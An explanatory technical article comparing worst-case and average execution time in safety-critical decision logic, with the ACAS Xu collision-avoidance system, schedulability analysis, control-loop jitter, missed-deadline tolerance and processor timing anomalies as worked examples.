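# Worst-case and average execution time in safety-critical decision logic, with decision diagrams and neural networks compared

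## Basic terms and the collision-avoidance example

A real-time system is a computer system that has to react to events around it within fixed time limits. Ermedahl and Engblom, in *Execution Time Analysis for Embedded Real-Time Systems*, consider such a system correct only if it produces the right result at the right time. Vehicles, aircraft and industrial plants depend on real-time systems. As well as the average speed of each critical program, the systems' designers therefore need to know its worst-case execution time (WCET), the longest time it can take on its hardware.

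Many real-time systems run a control loop. Once per period, the computer reads its sensors, decides what to do, sends out a command and waits for the next period. Each pass through the loop is one cycle, so a loop with a period of 10 milliseconds runs 100 cycles a second. The evaluator is the program or circuit that turns the current inputs into a decision. It can be a lookup table, a decision tree, a decision diagram or a neural network, and these differ in how long they take and how much that time varies.

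The deadline is the latest moment at which the answer may arrive. In a control loop it is often the end of the period, when new readings come in and the next computation has to start. A hard deadline must be met every time. An airbag controller, for example, has failed if it responds late, however good its computation was. A soft deadline can be missed occasionally. *The Worst-Case Execution-Time Problem* (Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, 2008) describes systems that have deadlines but need not strictly meet them. A telephone network can sometimes drop a call without endangering anyone. Ermedahl and Engblom point out that a mobile phone's radio signal code has hard deadlines, while its user interface does not.

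Execution time is the processor time that one run of a program needs, not counting time spent waiting for other tasks. Response time is the time from the arrival of a request to the finished answer, including waiting and interruptions. If a program needs 3 milliseconds of processor time, waits 2 milliseconds for another task and is interrupted for 1 millisecond, its execution time is 3 milliseconds and its response time is 6. The deadline applies to the response time, but analysts start with the execution time of each program alone. They then use these execution times in a schedulability analysis, which calculates whether all the programs on the computer can meet their deadlines together.

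Jitter is the variation in output time from one cycle to the next, measured from the start of each cycle. Suppose a controller issues its commands 4.0, 4.1 and 4.6 milliseconds into three successive cycles. The jitter is 0.6 milliseconds when expressed as a range, or 1.15 as the ratio of the latest time to the earliest. A program with a constant execution time can still show jitter, because other tasks may delay it in some cycles but not others.

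### One distribution of execution times

Wilhelm and colleagues draw a curve showing how often each execution time would occur if a program ran on every possible input, from every possible state of the hardware. A smaller curve beneath it shows the runs that a tester has measured. In an example with invented numbers, the large curve begins at 2.0 milliseconds, the best-case execution time. Most runs fall near the mean execution time, 2.6 milliseconds, and the curve thins out into a tail to the right. The slowest measured run took 4.1 milliseconds, the observed maximum, but the tail continues to 5.3 milliseconds, the worst-case execution time (WCET). The WCET bound, 6.0 milliseconds, is a value that an analysis has shown to be at least as large as the WCET, under stated assumptions about the hardware.

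The engineer usually knows the bound and the observed maximum but not the WCET, which lies between them. Inputs and hardware states combine in too many ways to test them all. A set of measurements may happen to include the slowest possible run, but the engineer could not tell this from the measurements alone.

With a deadline of 5.0 milliseconds, the program in the example passes every test with almost a millisecond to spare, but a run could still miss the deadline. With a deadline of 5.6 milliseconds, the program never misses, but the bound of 6.0 is too high to prove it. Only a deadline of 6.0 milliseconds or more is guaranteed to be met. Ermedahl and Engblom say that a WCET estimate must be safe, meaning no smaller than the WCET, and should be tight, meaning not much larger, because a loose bound makes designers reserve processor time that no run will use.

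The mean execution time depends on how often each input occurs, so a change in the traffic a system encounters can change the mean without changing the WCET.

Authors do not always distinguish these terms. Wilhelm and colleagues complained in 2008 that the timing literature often used "worst-case execution time" for estimates of it, and this still happens. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase for the longest of ten million measured runs, which is an observed maximum.

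Execution time varies mainly with the input and the state of the hardware, such as the contents of its cache (a small, fast memory). Input-induced variation is the variation that occurs when the hardware state is held fixed, and state-induced variation is the variation that occurs when the input is held fixed. Interference is delay caused by other cores or programs that use the same memory, bus or accelerator.

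How much a rare slow run matters depends on how often the loop runs. Take a loop with 100 cycles a second, in which each cycle has a one-in-a-million chance of overrunning its deadline. On average one overrun occurs per million cycles, and a million cycles last 10,000 seconds, so the loop overruns about every 2.8 hours. If the cycles are independent of one another, the chance of at least one overrun in an hour, or 360,000 cycles, is

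1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)³⁶⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.30.

Over ten hours it rises to about 97 percent. A fleet of 1,000 such machines would produce an overrun every ten seconds or so.

These overruns barely affect the mean. If a normal cycle takes 3 milliseconds and an overrun takes 12, the overruns raise the mean by only 9 nanoseconds. Testing can easily miss them too, because a trial of 100,000 independent cycles has about a 90 percent chance of containing none. Assuming independence is optimistic, since the cause of a delay can last for several cycles. When it does, the loop loses several answers in a row.

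### ACAS Xu

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is a family of systems that detect an approaching aircraft and advise a manoeuvre to avoid it. ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes collision avoidance as the last of three layers of protection, after airspace and flight planning and air traffic controllers' instructions. It is most active in the final minute before a potential collision. TCAS, the older system on airliners, relies on a large set of if-then rules. ACAS X replaces these rules with a table of numbers that designers compute in advance.

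NASA flew ACAS Xu on an unmanned Ikhana aircraft in the summer of 2017, in 250 scripted encounters over Edwards Air Force Base. *Comparative Analysis of ACAS-Xu and DAIDALUS Detect-and-Avoid Systems* (Davies and Wu, 2018) draws on that test. The industry standard for the system is RTCA's 1,935-page *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020).

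The system can advise both vertical manoeuvres and turns. Its horizontal logic, which advises turns, has become a common test case for research on decision logic. This logic considers the ownship, which carries the system, and one intruder at a time. Seven variables describe their encounter. The last column shows how finely the tables of Boniol and colleagues divide each one.

| Variable | Meaning | Unit | Values |
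|---|---|---|---|
| τ | Time until the aircraft lose vertical separation | s | 10 |
| ρ | Distance between the aircraft | ft | 41 |
| θ | Angle to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | rad | 39 |
| ψ | Heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | rad | 39 |
| v_own | Speed of the ownship | ft/s | 12 |
| v_int | Speed of the intruder | ft/s | 12 |
| a_prev | Previous advisory | none | 5 (one table for each) |

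The system outputs one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means that no manoeuvre is needed. The other four are weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right turns, where a weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.0. The inputs include the previous advisory so that the system can keep its advice consistent from one cycle to the next.

There are five tables, one for each previous advisory. Each has 10 × 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 = 89,799,840 states, so the five together hold about 449 million. One table occupies 944 megabytes. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) compressed an earlier version, which had 120 million states in all and needed over 2 gigabytes. Even that version was too large for certified aircraft computers, for which they considered anything below 120 megabytes small enough.

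To compute a table, the designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities. Collisions carry a large penalty, and alerts and reversals of advice carry smaller ones. Before the flight, dynamic programming works backwards from the moment of collision and assigns a score to every combination of state and advisory. During the flight, the onboard computer looks up the scores for the current state and picks the advisory with the best score.

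One decision can still take many lookups. Sensors are imperfect, so the tracking software supplies a set of weighted samples of the possible state, and the system averages the scores over them. The number of lookups per sample depends on how the system handles states that fall between grid points. Julian and colleagues, like Boniol and colleagues, describe using the nearest grid point, which takes one lookup per sample. For ACAS X in general, Katz and colleagues describe multilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the surrounding grid points. With six variables on the grid, this can require reading 2⁶ = 64 points per sample. When several intruders are near, the system scores the advisories for each intruder separately and then combines the scores.

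The same logic can take three forms:

- A lookup table stores the scores of all five advisories for every state, and the program finds the right entry by computing its position from the grid indices.
- A neural network stores a set of numerical weights from which it computes approximate scores. Julian and colleagues used 45 small networks, one for each combination of τ and previous advisory (their table had nine values of τ).
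- A binary decision diagram (BDD) stores a graph of yes-or-no tests on single input bits. Boniol and colleagues write the six grid indices as 30 bits, and their diagrams give exactly the table's advisory for every state but leave out the scores.

In place of a table's 944 megabytes, the networks need about 0.5 megabytes and the diagrams between 1.8 and 2.8.

The grid is finite, so a tester can try every input, and Boniol and colleagues checked the code of their diagrams against every table entry. Timing the code on every input would still not establish the WCET, because the same input can take longer when the hardware starts in a different state, and the tester cannot try every starting state.

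ACAS Xu updates its advisory once a second. In *ACAS Xu Processor Data Handler Manager Software Architecture Design*, Jovic (2019) shows the tracking module and the module that chooses the advisory each reporting at 1 hertz. Julian and colleagues also give one second as the time allotted between advisories. Bak and Tran (2022) used the same period in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* when they analysed the networks together with the motion of the aircraft.

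The system must handle up to 30 intruders, with several samples for each, so Julian and colleagues count hundreds of network evaluations per one-second cycle. If there are 300, each could take 3.3 milliseconds on average if the evaluator had the whole second, but tracking and other work use part of it. Most encounters involve a single intruder, so the typical load is far below the maximum the designers must plan for.

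A late advisory matters because the aircraft can approach each other very quickly. Bak and Tran take the operating range of the networks as 60,760 feet, about 10 nautical miles, with speeds of up to 1,200 feet a second for each aircraft. Two aircraft flying head-on at top speed close that distance in about 25 seconds, enough time for about 25 advisories. They come 2,400 feet closer each second, while a near mid-air collision is usually defined as a separation of less than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If a strong turn begins one cycle late, the ownship has turned three degrees less at every later moment of the manoeuvre.

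## Why the longest time can matter more than the mean

A slow run of the decision logic can hold up other programs on the same computer. It also makes the timing of the controller's output irregular, which can destabilise the machine under control. An evaluator with a lower worst-case execution time is therefore sometimes the better choice, even if its mean is higher.

### Fitting several tasks on one processor

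In many real-time systems each task has a fixed priority, and a task that becomes ready interrupts any task of lower priority. The lower-priority task then needs its own execution time plus the time of everything that interrupts it. Response-time analysis calculates this total for the worst case. Cervin, Lincoln and colleagues (2004), in *The Jitter Margin and Its Application in the Design of Real-Time Control*, give the standard equation, which Joseph and Pandya published in 1986:

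R = C + Σⱼ ⌈R / Tⱼ⌉ Cⱼ

Here R is the worst-case response time of the task and C is its own execution time. The sum covers every higher-priority task j, with period Tⱼ and execution time Cⱼ. The term ⌈R / Tⱼ⌉, which is R / Tⱼ rounded up, is the largest number of times that task j can delay the task. Since R appears on both sides, engineers solve the equation iteratively. They substitute C for R on the right, calculate the result, substitute that for R, and repeat until the value stops changing. The equation applies to tasks that share one processor, never wait for one another, and have deadlines no longer than their periods.

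Suppose the decision logic runs every 10 milliseconds at high priority. A second task runs every 20 milliseconds at lower priority, needs 5 milliseconds of processor time and must finish within 10 milliseconds. The engineer can choose between two versions of the logic. Version A takes 0.9 milliseconds in 59 runs out of 60 and 7 milliseconds in the other, a mean of about 1 millisecond. Version B always takes 3 milliseconds.

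With version A, the calculation starts from R = 5 and gives 5 + 1 × 7 = 12. An interval of 12 milliseconds can contain two runs of the logic, so the next step is 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. An interval of 19 milliseconds can also contain only two runs, so the result stays at 19. The second task can therefore take 19 milliseconds, which is well past its deadline. With version B, the result is 5 + 1 × 3 = 8, so the second task always meets its deadline.

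A single long run of version A is enough to break the deadline, even though the equation would give 6 milliseconds, with 4 to spare, if the engineer used the mean instead of the maximum. After a long run, the second task starts at 7 milliseconds, completes 3 milliseconds of work before the logic interrupts it at 10, and finishes at 12.9. If the two tasks become ready together every 20 milliseconds, this happens every 1.2 seconds on average. The worst case of 19 milliseconds requires two long runs in a row, which occur about every 72 seconds if the runs are independent. Making long runs rarer would lower the mean and make misses less frequent, but the worst case would still be 19 milliseconds.

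A guarantee requires every C in the equation to be a WCET bound, which static analysis can provide. Overestimating is safe, because a larger Cⱼ never makes R smaller. In this example, the second task meets its deadline as long as the logic never needs more than 5 milliseconds. A version that always took 4.9 milliseconds would pass, but version A fails even though it is almost five times as fast on average.

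A small change in a task's execution time can also cause a large change in its response time. In *Comparative Assessment and Evaluation of Jitter Control Methods*, Buttazzo and Cervin (2007) describe three tasks with constant execution times of 2, 3 and 2 units and periods of 6, 8 and 12. The third task has the lowest priority, and its response time varies between 4 and 12 units. If its execution time falls from 2 units to 1, the variation shrinks from 8 units to 3, because the third task can now finish just before the first task starts again.

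### The Mars Pathfinder resets

Real tasks often do wait for one another, and this caused a well-known failure on NASA's Mars Pathfinder, which landed on 4 July 1997. *Mars Rover Experience with Threads* (Jones, 1997) recounts that the spacecraft's computer began to reset itself a few days later. *What really happened on Mars?* (Reeves, 1997) gives a first-hand account of the cause by the leader of the flight software team.

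The software worked in cycles of 125 milliseconds. In each cycle, a distribution task passed on the data that had arrived from the spacecraft's instruments and devices. Later in the cycle, a higher-priority scheduling task prepared the next exchange of data. The distribution task had to finish before the scheduling task began. If it missed this hard deadline, the computer reset.

The distribution task shared a lock with the low-priority task that ran the weather instrument. A lock lets only one task at a time use a resource. In the bad cycles, several medium-priority tasks interrupted the weather task just after it took the lock. The distribution task outranked them but still had to wait, because the weather task could not release the lock while they ran. Engineers call this priority inversion. When the scheduling task started, it detected that the distribution task had not finished and triggered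 the reset.

The waiting lengthened the distribution task's response time but not its execution time. Analysts account for such waits by adding a blocking term B to the right-hand side of the equation. With priority inheritance, a task that holds a lock temporarily takes on the priority of the task waiting for it. B is then at most the time the weather task needs the lock. Without inheritance, B also includes the time that medium-priority tasks run while the weather task holds the lock.

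Wind River, the maker of the operating system, had left priority inheritance off by default in this function for best performance. Reeves's team switched it on, which stopped the resets, and Wind River judged that the loss of speed would be minimal. The default setting had saved a little time in ordinary cycles but left the worst-case time almost unlimited.

The team saw the problem in testing before landing but could not reproduce it. Its tests before launch covered data rates only up to what it then considered the best case, and the rates on Mars were higher. After the failure, engineers repeated the same activities in the laboratory and reproduced the reset in less than 18 hours, or at most about 520,000 cycles. Each reset only postponed the rest of the day's activities until the next day, and the spacecraft lost no data it had already collected.

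### How delay and jitter affect a control loop

A feedback controller measures the plant (the machine or process under control), compares the measurement with a target and sends out a correction. If the correction arrives late, the plant's state has already changed. With enough delay, the controller pushes the plant in the direction it is already swinging, which makes each swing larger than the last.

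Control engineers calculate the tolerable delay from two quantities. The crossover frequency ω_c is roughly the fastest oscillation to which the loop still responds strongly. The phase margin φ_m is the extra lag, measured as an angle, that the loop can tolerate at that frequency before becoming unstable. A delay of L seconds adds a lag of ω_c × L, so the longest constant delay the loop can tolerate, called its delay margin, is about φ_m / ω_c.

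Cervin and colleagues calculate the delay margin for two controllers of the same plant, both with a period of 10 milliseconds. The first is a PID controller, the most common industrial type, and its delay margin is 7.8 milliseconds. The second is an LQG controller, designed by an optimisation that accounts for a known delay, here 5 milliseconds. At that delay, its phase margin is 34.9 degrees (0.609 radians) and its crossover frequency is 57.9 radians per second. Dividing the phase margin in radians by the crossover frequency shows that it can tolerate about 10.5 milliseconds of further delay, so its delay margin is about 15.5 milliseconds.

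A designer can plan for a constant delay by including it in the plant's model. If each command takes effect one period late, the model's state must include the previous command. *Control-System Stability Under Consecutive Deadline Misses Constraints* (Maggio, Hamann and colleagues, 2020) shows how to check such a loop. One matrix describes how the state changes from one cycle to the next, and the loop is stable if all the matrix's eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in magnitude. If the delay varies, the matrix changes from cycle to cycle, and the loop can be unstable even when each matrix would be stable on its own.

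Cervin and colleagues introduced the jitter margin to deal with varying delays. They split the delay into a constant part L, which is the shortest delay, and the jitter J, which is the difference between the longest and shortest delays. The jitter margin J_m(L) is the largest jitter for which the loop remains stable however the delay varies between L and L + J_m(L). They compute it from a theorem by Kao and Lincoln. A loop that meets the theorem's condition is guaranteed to be stable, but one that doesn't may be stable too.

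The PID controller's jitter margin is at most 3.7 milliseconds, less than half its delay margin of 7.8 milliseconds. Suppose the two versions of the decision logic computed this controller's output at the highest priority. Version B would cause a constant delay of 3 milliseconds, well within the delay margin. Version A's delay would vary between 0.9 and 7 milliseconds. Any delay in that range would be harmless if it stayed constant, but the jitter of 6.1 milliseconds exceeds the jitter margin, so the theorem would no longer guarantee stability.

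The jitter margin also gives a physically meaningful deadline, D = L + J_m(L). For the PID controller with no known minimum delay, D is 3.7 milliseconds, although the controller's period is 10 milliseconds. A designer who wants good control as well as stability must set a tighter limit. For the LQG controller with a minimum delay of 5 milliseconds, Cervin and colleagues require a remaining phase margin of 20 degrees, which reduces the permitted jitter to 1.4 milliseconds and gives a deadline of 6.4 milliseconds.

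In another example, three controllers shared one processor, each with a constant execution time of 0.15 milliseconds. The other two could interrupt the third, so its response time varied from 0.15 to 0.90 milliseconds. This jitter of 0.75 milliseconds exceeded the controller's jitter margin of 0.47 milliseconds, and the loop came close to instability in a simulation. Adjusting all three periods cut the jitter to 0.30 milliseconds and left the loop with a comfortable margin.

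Engineers can also design the controller to tolerate a stated amount of jitter. *Robust Control Design for LTI Systems with Sampling-Time Jitter* (2026) presents a method for jitter in when the controller reads its sensors. The designer chooses the largest jitter the controller must withstand, and standard software finds a controller that is provably stable for every sequence of delays within that limit. A higher limit reduces performance somewhat when the timing is perfect. To choose the limit, the designer still needs a reliable maximum, which a mean cannot provide.

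### Releasing the output at a fixed time

Another way to remove jitter is to hold each result until a fixed time, an approach called logical execution time. Henzinger, Horowitz and Kirsch (2003), in *Giotto*, describe a programming language built on this idea. A Giotto task reads its inputs at the start of its period, and its outputs change only at the end, even if the computation finishes much earlier. In between, the system may run the task at any time and interrupt it as often as necessary. The same sensor readings therefore lead to the same outputs at the same times on any computer that is fast enough. To check that a computer is fast enough, the Giotto compiler needs the worst-case execution time of every task.

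Maggio and colleagues, three of whom worked at the car supplier Bosch, report that this has become common practice in industry. Robotics software often lacks such a rule. ROS 2, a widely used framework for robots, runs each piece of code when its message arrives, so the order can change between runs. In *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (2026), Teper, Lin and colleagues run unmodified ROS 2 programs under a system that assigns a fixed delay to each connection. On a reference system for self-driving software, this made the order of execution the same every time and the delays consistent.

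Releasing output at fixed times slows the response. If version A releases its output at the end of each 10-millisecond period, a result that is usually ready after 0.9 milliseconds waits another 9.1 milliseconds. The LQG controller above would remain stable with this delay, but the PID controller would not, since 10 milliseconds is more than its delay margin. Buttazzo and Cervin warn that the added delay can do more harm than the jitter it removes. In simulations, they compared fixed output times with two alternatives, giving tasks shorter deadlines and running them without interruption. Shorter deadlines, which reduce both delay and jitter, gave the best control in most configurations.

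The controller can release its output before the period ends. Version B could do so after 3 milliseconds, whereas version A would have to wait at least 7 to be sure of having a result. Under this scheme, the longest execution time determines how fast the controller can react, and version A's lower mean does not benefit the loop.

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Claviere, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) models the ACAS Xu networks with commands released at fixed times. The controller reads the positions of the aircraft at the start of each period and evaluates one network during it. The resulting turn rate applies throughout the next period. With a one-second period, the reading behind a command is one second old when the command takes effect and two seconds old when it expires.

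The proof uses a model to calculate which positions the aircraft can reach. It divides the possible starting situations into 198,764 small sets and shows that no collision follows for 90.3 percent of the space. In the model, the flights are identical whether a network needs 1 millisecond or 900. If a network occasionally needs 1,100 milliseconds, it falls outside the model and the proof no longer applies to it.

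### Systems that tolerate missed deadlines

Many control systems still work if they occasionally miss a deadline. Researchers call a task weakly hard if it may miss deadlines, but only within a precise limit, such as at most 3 misses in any 5 consecutive cycles. Another common limit is on the number of misses in a row.

Maggio and colleagues calculate how many consecutive missed deadlines a given controller can tolerate. They use one matrix for a cycle that meets its deadline and another for a cycle that misses it, so any permitted sequence of hits and misses corresponds to a product of these matrices. The loop is stable if every such product shrinks towards zero in the long run, which happens exactly when the joint spectral radius, the fastest possible growth per step, is below 1. No algorithm can determine this in every case, but software usually finds close upper and lower bounds on the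 radius.

The result depends on what the system does after a missed deadline. It can set the command to zero or hold the previous one, and it can stop the late computation, let it finish and skip the next one, or let it finish and queue the next one behind it. Maggio and colleagues applied the analysis to an unstable plant, comparable to a balancing Segway, and to the motor of an electric steering system. The table gives the number of consecutive misses for which they could prove stability.

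| After a miss | Unstable plant, 10 ms period | Steering motor, 10 µs period |
|---|---|---|
| Zero command, stop the computation | 1 | any number |
| Zero command, skip the next | 1 | 17 |
| Zero command, queue the next | 1 | 1 |
| Hold command, stop the computation | 5 | 2 |
| Hold command, skip the next | 2 | 1 |
| Hold command, queue the next | 0 | 0 |

The motor is stable without control, which is why it can tolerate so many missed deadlines when the command is set to zero. The unstable plant does better when the system holds the previous command. Maggio and colleagues add that stability is a low standard, since a controller can remain stable through several misses and still perform badly. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* finds their analysis pessimistic for more general patterns of misses and extends it to cover them.

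Engineers can also account for misses when they design the controller. Seidel, Maggio and Allgöwer (2026), in *A Controller Synthesis Framework for Weakly-Hard Control Systems*, did this for a small pendulum that a motor has to balance upright, with the controller running every 5 milliseconds. They tested each controller in 100 trials of about two minutes, deliberately causing misses. In the harshest test, with up to 7 misses in any 10 cycles and a zero command after each miss, a standard optimal controller kept the pendulum upright for 18 percent of the time, the best new controller for 97 percent and an older hand-written controller for 96 percent. The new controllers had a clearer advantage over the older one with up to 3 misses in any 5 cycles and the previous command held after each miss. They kept the pendulum upright for 99 to 100 percent of the time, compared with 82 to 91 percent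 for the older controller and 23 to 52 percent for the optimal one.

These results weaken the case for treating every deadline as hard, but the mean alone is still not enough. The engineer also has to know how many misses can occur and how close together they can be. Version A has the same mean whether its long runs are evenly spaced or come in groups of five, but the unstable plant in the table could tolerate single misses under most of the strategies and groups of five under only one. The calculations also assume linear controllers, so they do not apply directly to ACAS Xu, which chooses among five fixed advisories.

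### The cost of reserving for the worst case

A guarantee for version A requires reserving 7 milliseconds of processor time in every 10, but the logic uses only 1 on average. The other 6 milliseconds, 60 percent of the processor's time, are usually idle. Work without a deadline can use that time, but no task that needs a guarantee can rely on it. Maggio and colleagues write that many industrial applications are meant to load the processor above 80 percent to save money, which worst-case methods can rarely achieve, especially on processors with several cores. Many companies therefore design for the average execution time plus a safety margin. Their systems then miss deadlines mainly in short periods of overload, and tend to miss several in a row.

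Steve Vestal proposed a compromise in 2007 for mixed-criticality systems, in which tasks of different importance share a processor. Each task has several execution-time budgets, from an optimistic one based on measurements to a cautious one backed by strong evidence. When engineers check a task's deadline, they use the budgets that match that task's importance. Suppose the decision logic is critical, with budgets of 2 and 7 milliseconds, and the second task is not. The check of the second task uses the logic's lower budget and gives 5 + 2 = 7 milliseconds, so it passes. The check of the logic uses 7 milliseconds, which fits into its period of 10. In later versions of the scheme, the system suspends the less important tasks whenever the logic exceeds its lower budget. If the second task were more critical than the logic, its check would have to use the logic's 7-millisecond budget and would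 fail as before.

Designers can also isolate the critical program from less important ones. *Jiao* (2026) describes a robot-arm controller that runs 1,000 cycles a second and shares a computer with other software. Isolating the controller reduced the largest observed deviation in cycle length from 321.5 microseconds, almost a third of a cycle, to 32.8 microseconds. The share of cycles that deviated by more than 50 microseconds fell from 2.04 percent to zero.

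### Where the mean is the right measure

Only the total time matters for some work, such as computing the ACAS Xu tables before flight or simulating millions of encounters to test them. It isn't a problem if one simulated encounter takes seven times as long as the others, because nobody is waiting for its result.

Energy use also depends mainly on the mean. At 100 cycles a second, version A keeps the processor busy 10% of the time and version B 30%. If the processor draws 2 watts more when busy than when idle, version A adds an average of 0.2 watts and version B adds 0.6. On a small battery-powered aircraft, this difference could outweigh the benefit of version B's more regular timing, provided that version A's longest run still fits the schedule.

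The mean also matters more when one deadline covers many evaluations. Suppose ACAS Xu needs 300 evaluations per one-second cycle and uses version A for each. In the worst case they take 2,100 milliseconds, more than twice the time available. If the long runs are independent, however, the total is about 300 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 14, and an overrun is practically impossible. That assumption is weak because many of the evaluations use slightly different estimates of the same intruder's position, so if one is slow, the others may well be slow too.

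## Why execution time varies, and how predictability is defined

Chen's *Timing Predictability and How to Achieve It* traces variation in execution time to the input, the hardware state and interference. A program whose execution time barely changes with these factors is easier to schedule, but researchers disagree about how to measure predictability.

### Causes of variation

A program with branches executes different instructions for different inputs. Hölscher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *WCDT*, studied this effect in decision trees written as nested if-else statements. They used an analysis tool to calculate a WCET bound for every path through randomly generated trees, and then fitted a formula to the results. For trees up to 10 levels deep, it is

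bound ≈ 235.5 + 27.4 d + 8.8 t cycles,

where d is the number of tests on the path and t is the number of jumps, meaning branches after which execution continues elsewhere in the code and not at the next instruction. A path with 4 tests and 1 jump gets a bound of 354 cycles, and one with 10 tests and 6 jumps gets 562. For maximum depths from 4 to 18, each test adds 25 to 29 cycles and each jump 4 to 11.

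In larger systems, the path can depend on a whole traffic scene. Alcon, Brando and colleagues examined Apollo, Baidu's open-source self-driving software, in *Main Sources of Variability and Non-Determinism in AD Software*. Apollo's execution time can change with the number, type and location of the objects it detects. They also list earlier inputs and random choices within the algorithms as sources of variation.

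The cache holds copies of recently used data and instructions. If the processor finds what it needs there (a hit), the access usually takes one or a few cycles. Otherwise (a miss), it fetches the data from slower memory. Misses occur when a program uses data for the first time, or when other data has replaced it in the cache. *Worst-case performance for real-time systems* (Schoeberl, Jellum and colleagues, 2025) gives a penalty of 21 cycles per data miss, or 0.26 microseconds at 80 megahertz, for Patmos, a research processor designed for predictable timing. A program that reads 40 separate items would take 840 cycles longer with an empty cache than with one that already holds them. Faster processors have a wider speed gap between cache and main memory, and a single instruction can take a hundred times as long in one run as in another.

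A pipeline works on several instructions at once, fetching one while it decodes another and executes a third. It stalls when an instruction needs a result that is not ready. At a branch, the processor often has to fetch the next instructions before the branch's outcome is known. If it fetches the wrong ones, it discards them and fetches the right ones. In the processor that Hölscher and colleagues modelled, a branch takes one cycle if execution continues with the next instruction, but a jump empties the pipeline and may also cause a cache miss. More complex processors predict each branch from its past behaviour, and a wrong prediction typically adds 10 to 20 cycles. The same input can therefore take longer after a run that took different branches.

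Main memory adds a delay that the program does not cause. It stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so the memory controller must refresh the charges regularly. With DDR4, a common type of memory, a refresh starts every 7.8 microseconds on average at normal temperatures and blocks an 8-gigabit chip for about 350 nanoseconds. An access that arrives just after a refresh starts must wait nearly that long. Refreshes are not synchronized with the program, so they delay different accesses in different runs.

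The operating system can cause much longer delays. When a device such as a network card signals an interrupt, the processor stops the program and runs a handler, typically for a few microseconds. A page fault occurs when a program uses a part of its memory that the operating system has not yet made available. Handling it takes around a microsecond if the data is already in main memory, roughly 100 microseconds if it must be read from a solid-state drive, and several milliseconds from a hard disk. Real-time programs usually avoid page faults by loading all their memory at the start and locking it in place. If a higher-priority task preempts the program, the delay lasts as long as that task needs to run.

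Time spent on interrupts and other tasks is part of a program's response time, but not its execution time. A timer that records only when the program starts and finishes includes this time, so reported execution times may include it too. Preemption can also lengthen the execution time itself, because the other task may replace cached data that the program still needs. Rouizi, Asavoae and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Timing Anomalies in Predictable In-Order Pipelines*, point out that the resulting accesses to the next level of cache can evict more data. If a preemption on Patmos removed 100 cache entries that the program still needed, reloading them would take 2,100 cycles, or 26 microseconds.

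On a multicore processor, programs on different cores compete for memory and the bus that leads to it. Suppose four cores take turns on a bus and each access occupies it for 21 cycles. A core may then wait up to 63 cycles for its turn, so a cache miss can take 84 cycles instead of 21. With 40 misses, this interference could add up to 2,520 cycles to a program's execution time, even though its code is unchanged. Graphics processors and other accelerators that share the memory cause similar delays.

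Designers can give each core fixed time slots on the bus, so that its waiting time does not depend on the other cores. Each core must then wait for its slot even when the bus is idle. Alcon and colleagues note that the automotive safety standard ISO 26262 requires evidence of "freedom from interference", and that aviation guidance asks developers to identify and mitigate the channels through which programs can delay one another.

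### Timing anomalies

A cache hit is faster than a miss, but it can make the whole program slower. *A Definition and Classification of Timing Anomalies*, by Reineke, Wachter and colleagues, traces this idea to a 1999 paper by Lundqvist and Stenström, who called such effects timing anomalies.

Rouizi and colleagues give an example of a processor that can execute instructions out of order. The processor has three execution units and fetches four instructions, A to D, one per cycle. Instruction A takes 1 cycle to execute if its data is in the cache and 3 if it is not. B needs the result of A, and D needs the result of C. B and C both need unit 2, for 3 cycles each, and D needs unit 3 for 4 cycles. The table shows the cycles in which each instruction executes.

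| Instruction | Unit | Needs result of | If A hits | If A misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | none | 3 | 3–5 |
| B | 2 | A | 4–6 | 8–10 |
| C | 2 | none | 7–9 | 5–7 |
| D | 3 | C | 10–13 | 8–11 |
| Whole sequence complete | | | 14 | 13 |

After a hit, B can start in cycle 4 and occupies unit 2. C is ready one cycle later but waits until cycle 7, which delays D, the longest instruction. After a miss, B is still waiting for A in cycle 5, so C goes first and D can start in cycle 8. B finishes late, but no other instruction depends on its result. The processor completes the instructions in their original order, B in cycle 11, C in cycle 12 and D in cycle 13. Although the miss takes 2 cycles longer than the hit, the sequence finishes 1 cycle earlier.

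An analysis tool often cannot determine whether an access will hit or miss. To be safe, it then has to follow both possibilities, because assuming the local worst case, a miss, can give a bound that is too low. Here it would give a bound of 13 cycles for a sequence that can take 14. Twenty uncertain accesses can produce 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million, although the tool can merge those that lead to the same hardware state.

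A second shortcut is to calculate the time assuming every access hits, then add a fixed penalty for each possible miss. Amplification anomalies, in which a small delay grows into a larger one, make this unsafe too. Rouizi and colleagues give an example on a simple in-order pipeline, where a miss takes 3 cycles and a hit takes 1. Instructions B and C both miss the data cache, and the processor must fetch instruction D from main memory. If instruction A hits, the bus is free in time to fetch D at once, and the sequence finishes in cycle 14. If A misses, it occupies the bus, and B and C then go ahead of D because data accesses have priority. The sequence then finishes in cycle 19, whereas adding the 2-cycle penalty to 14 would give only 16.

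Reineke and colleagues class the first example as a scheduling anomaly and describe two other kinds. In a speculation anomaly, a cache hit gives the processor time to fetch instructions from the wrong side of a branch, and these displace useful cache contents. A miss would have delayed the fetching until the processor had resolved the branch. In a cache anomaly, a miss leaves the cache with contents that suit the following instructions better than a hit would. This can occur on the Motorola ColdFire 5307 because of how it chooses which cache entry to replace, so its simple in-order pipeline is not enough to prevent anomalies.

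### Strictly in-order processors

*Design and Analysis of SIC* (Hahn and Reineke, 2018) presents a strictly in-order core (SIC), a processor core in which a cache hit cannot make the program slower than a miss would. Memory accesses use the bus in program order, so the core cannot fetch a later instruction from main memory while an earlier load or store is pending. The core also does not predict branches.

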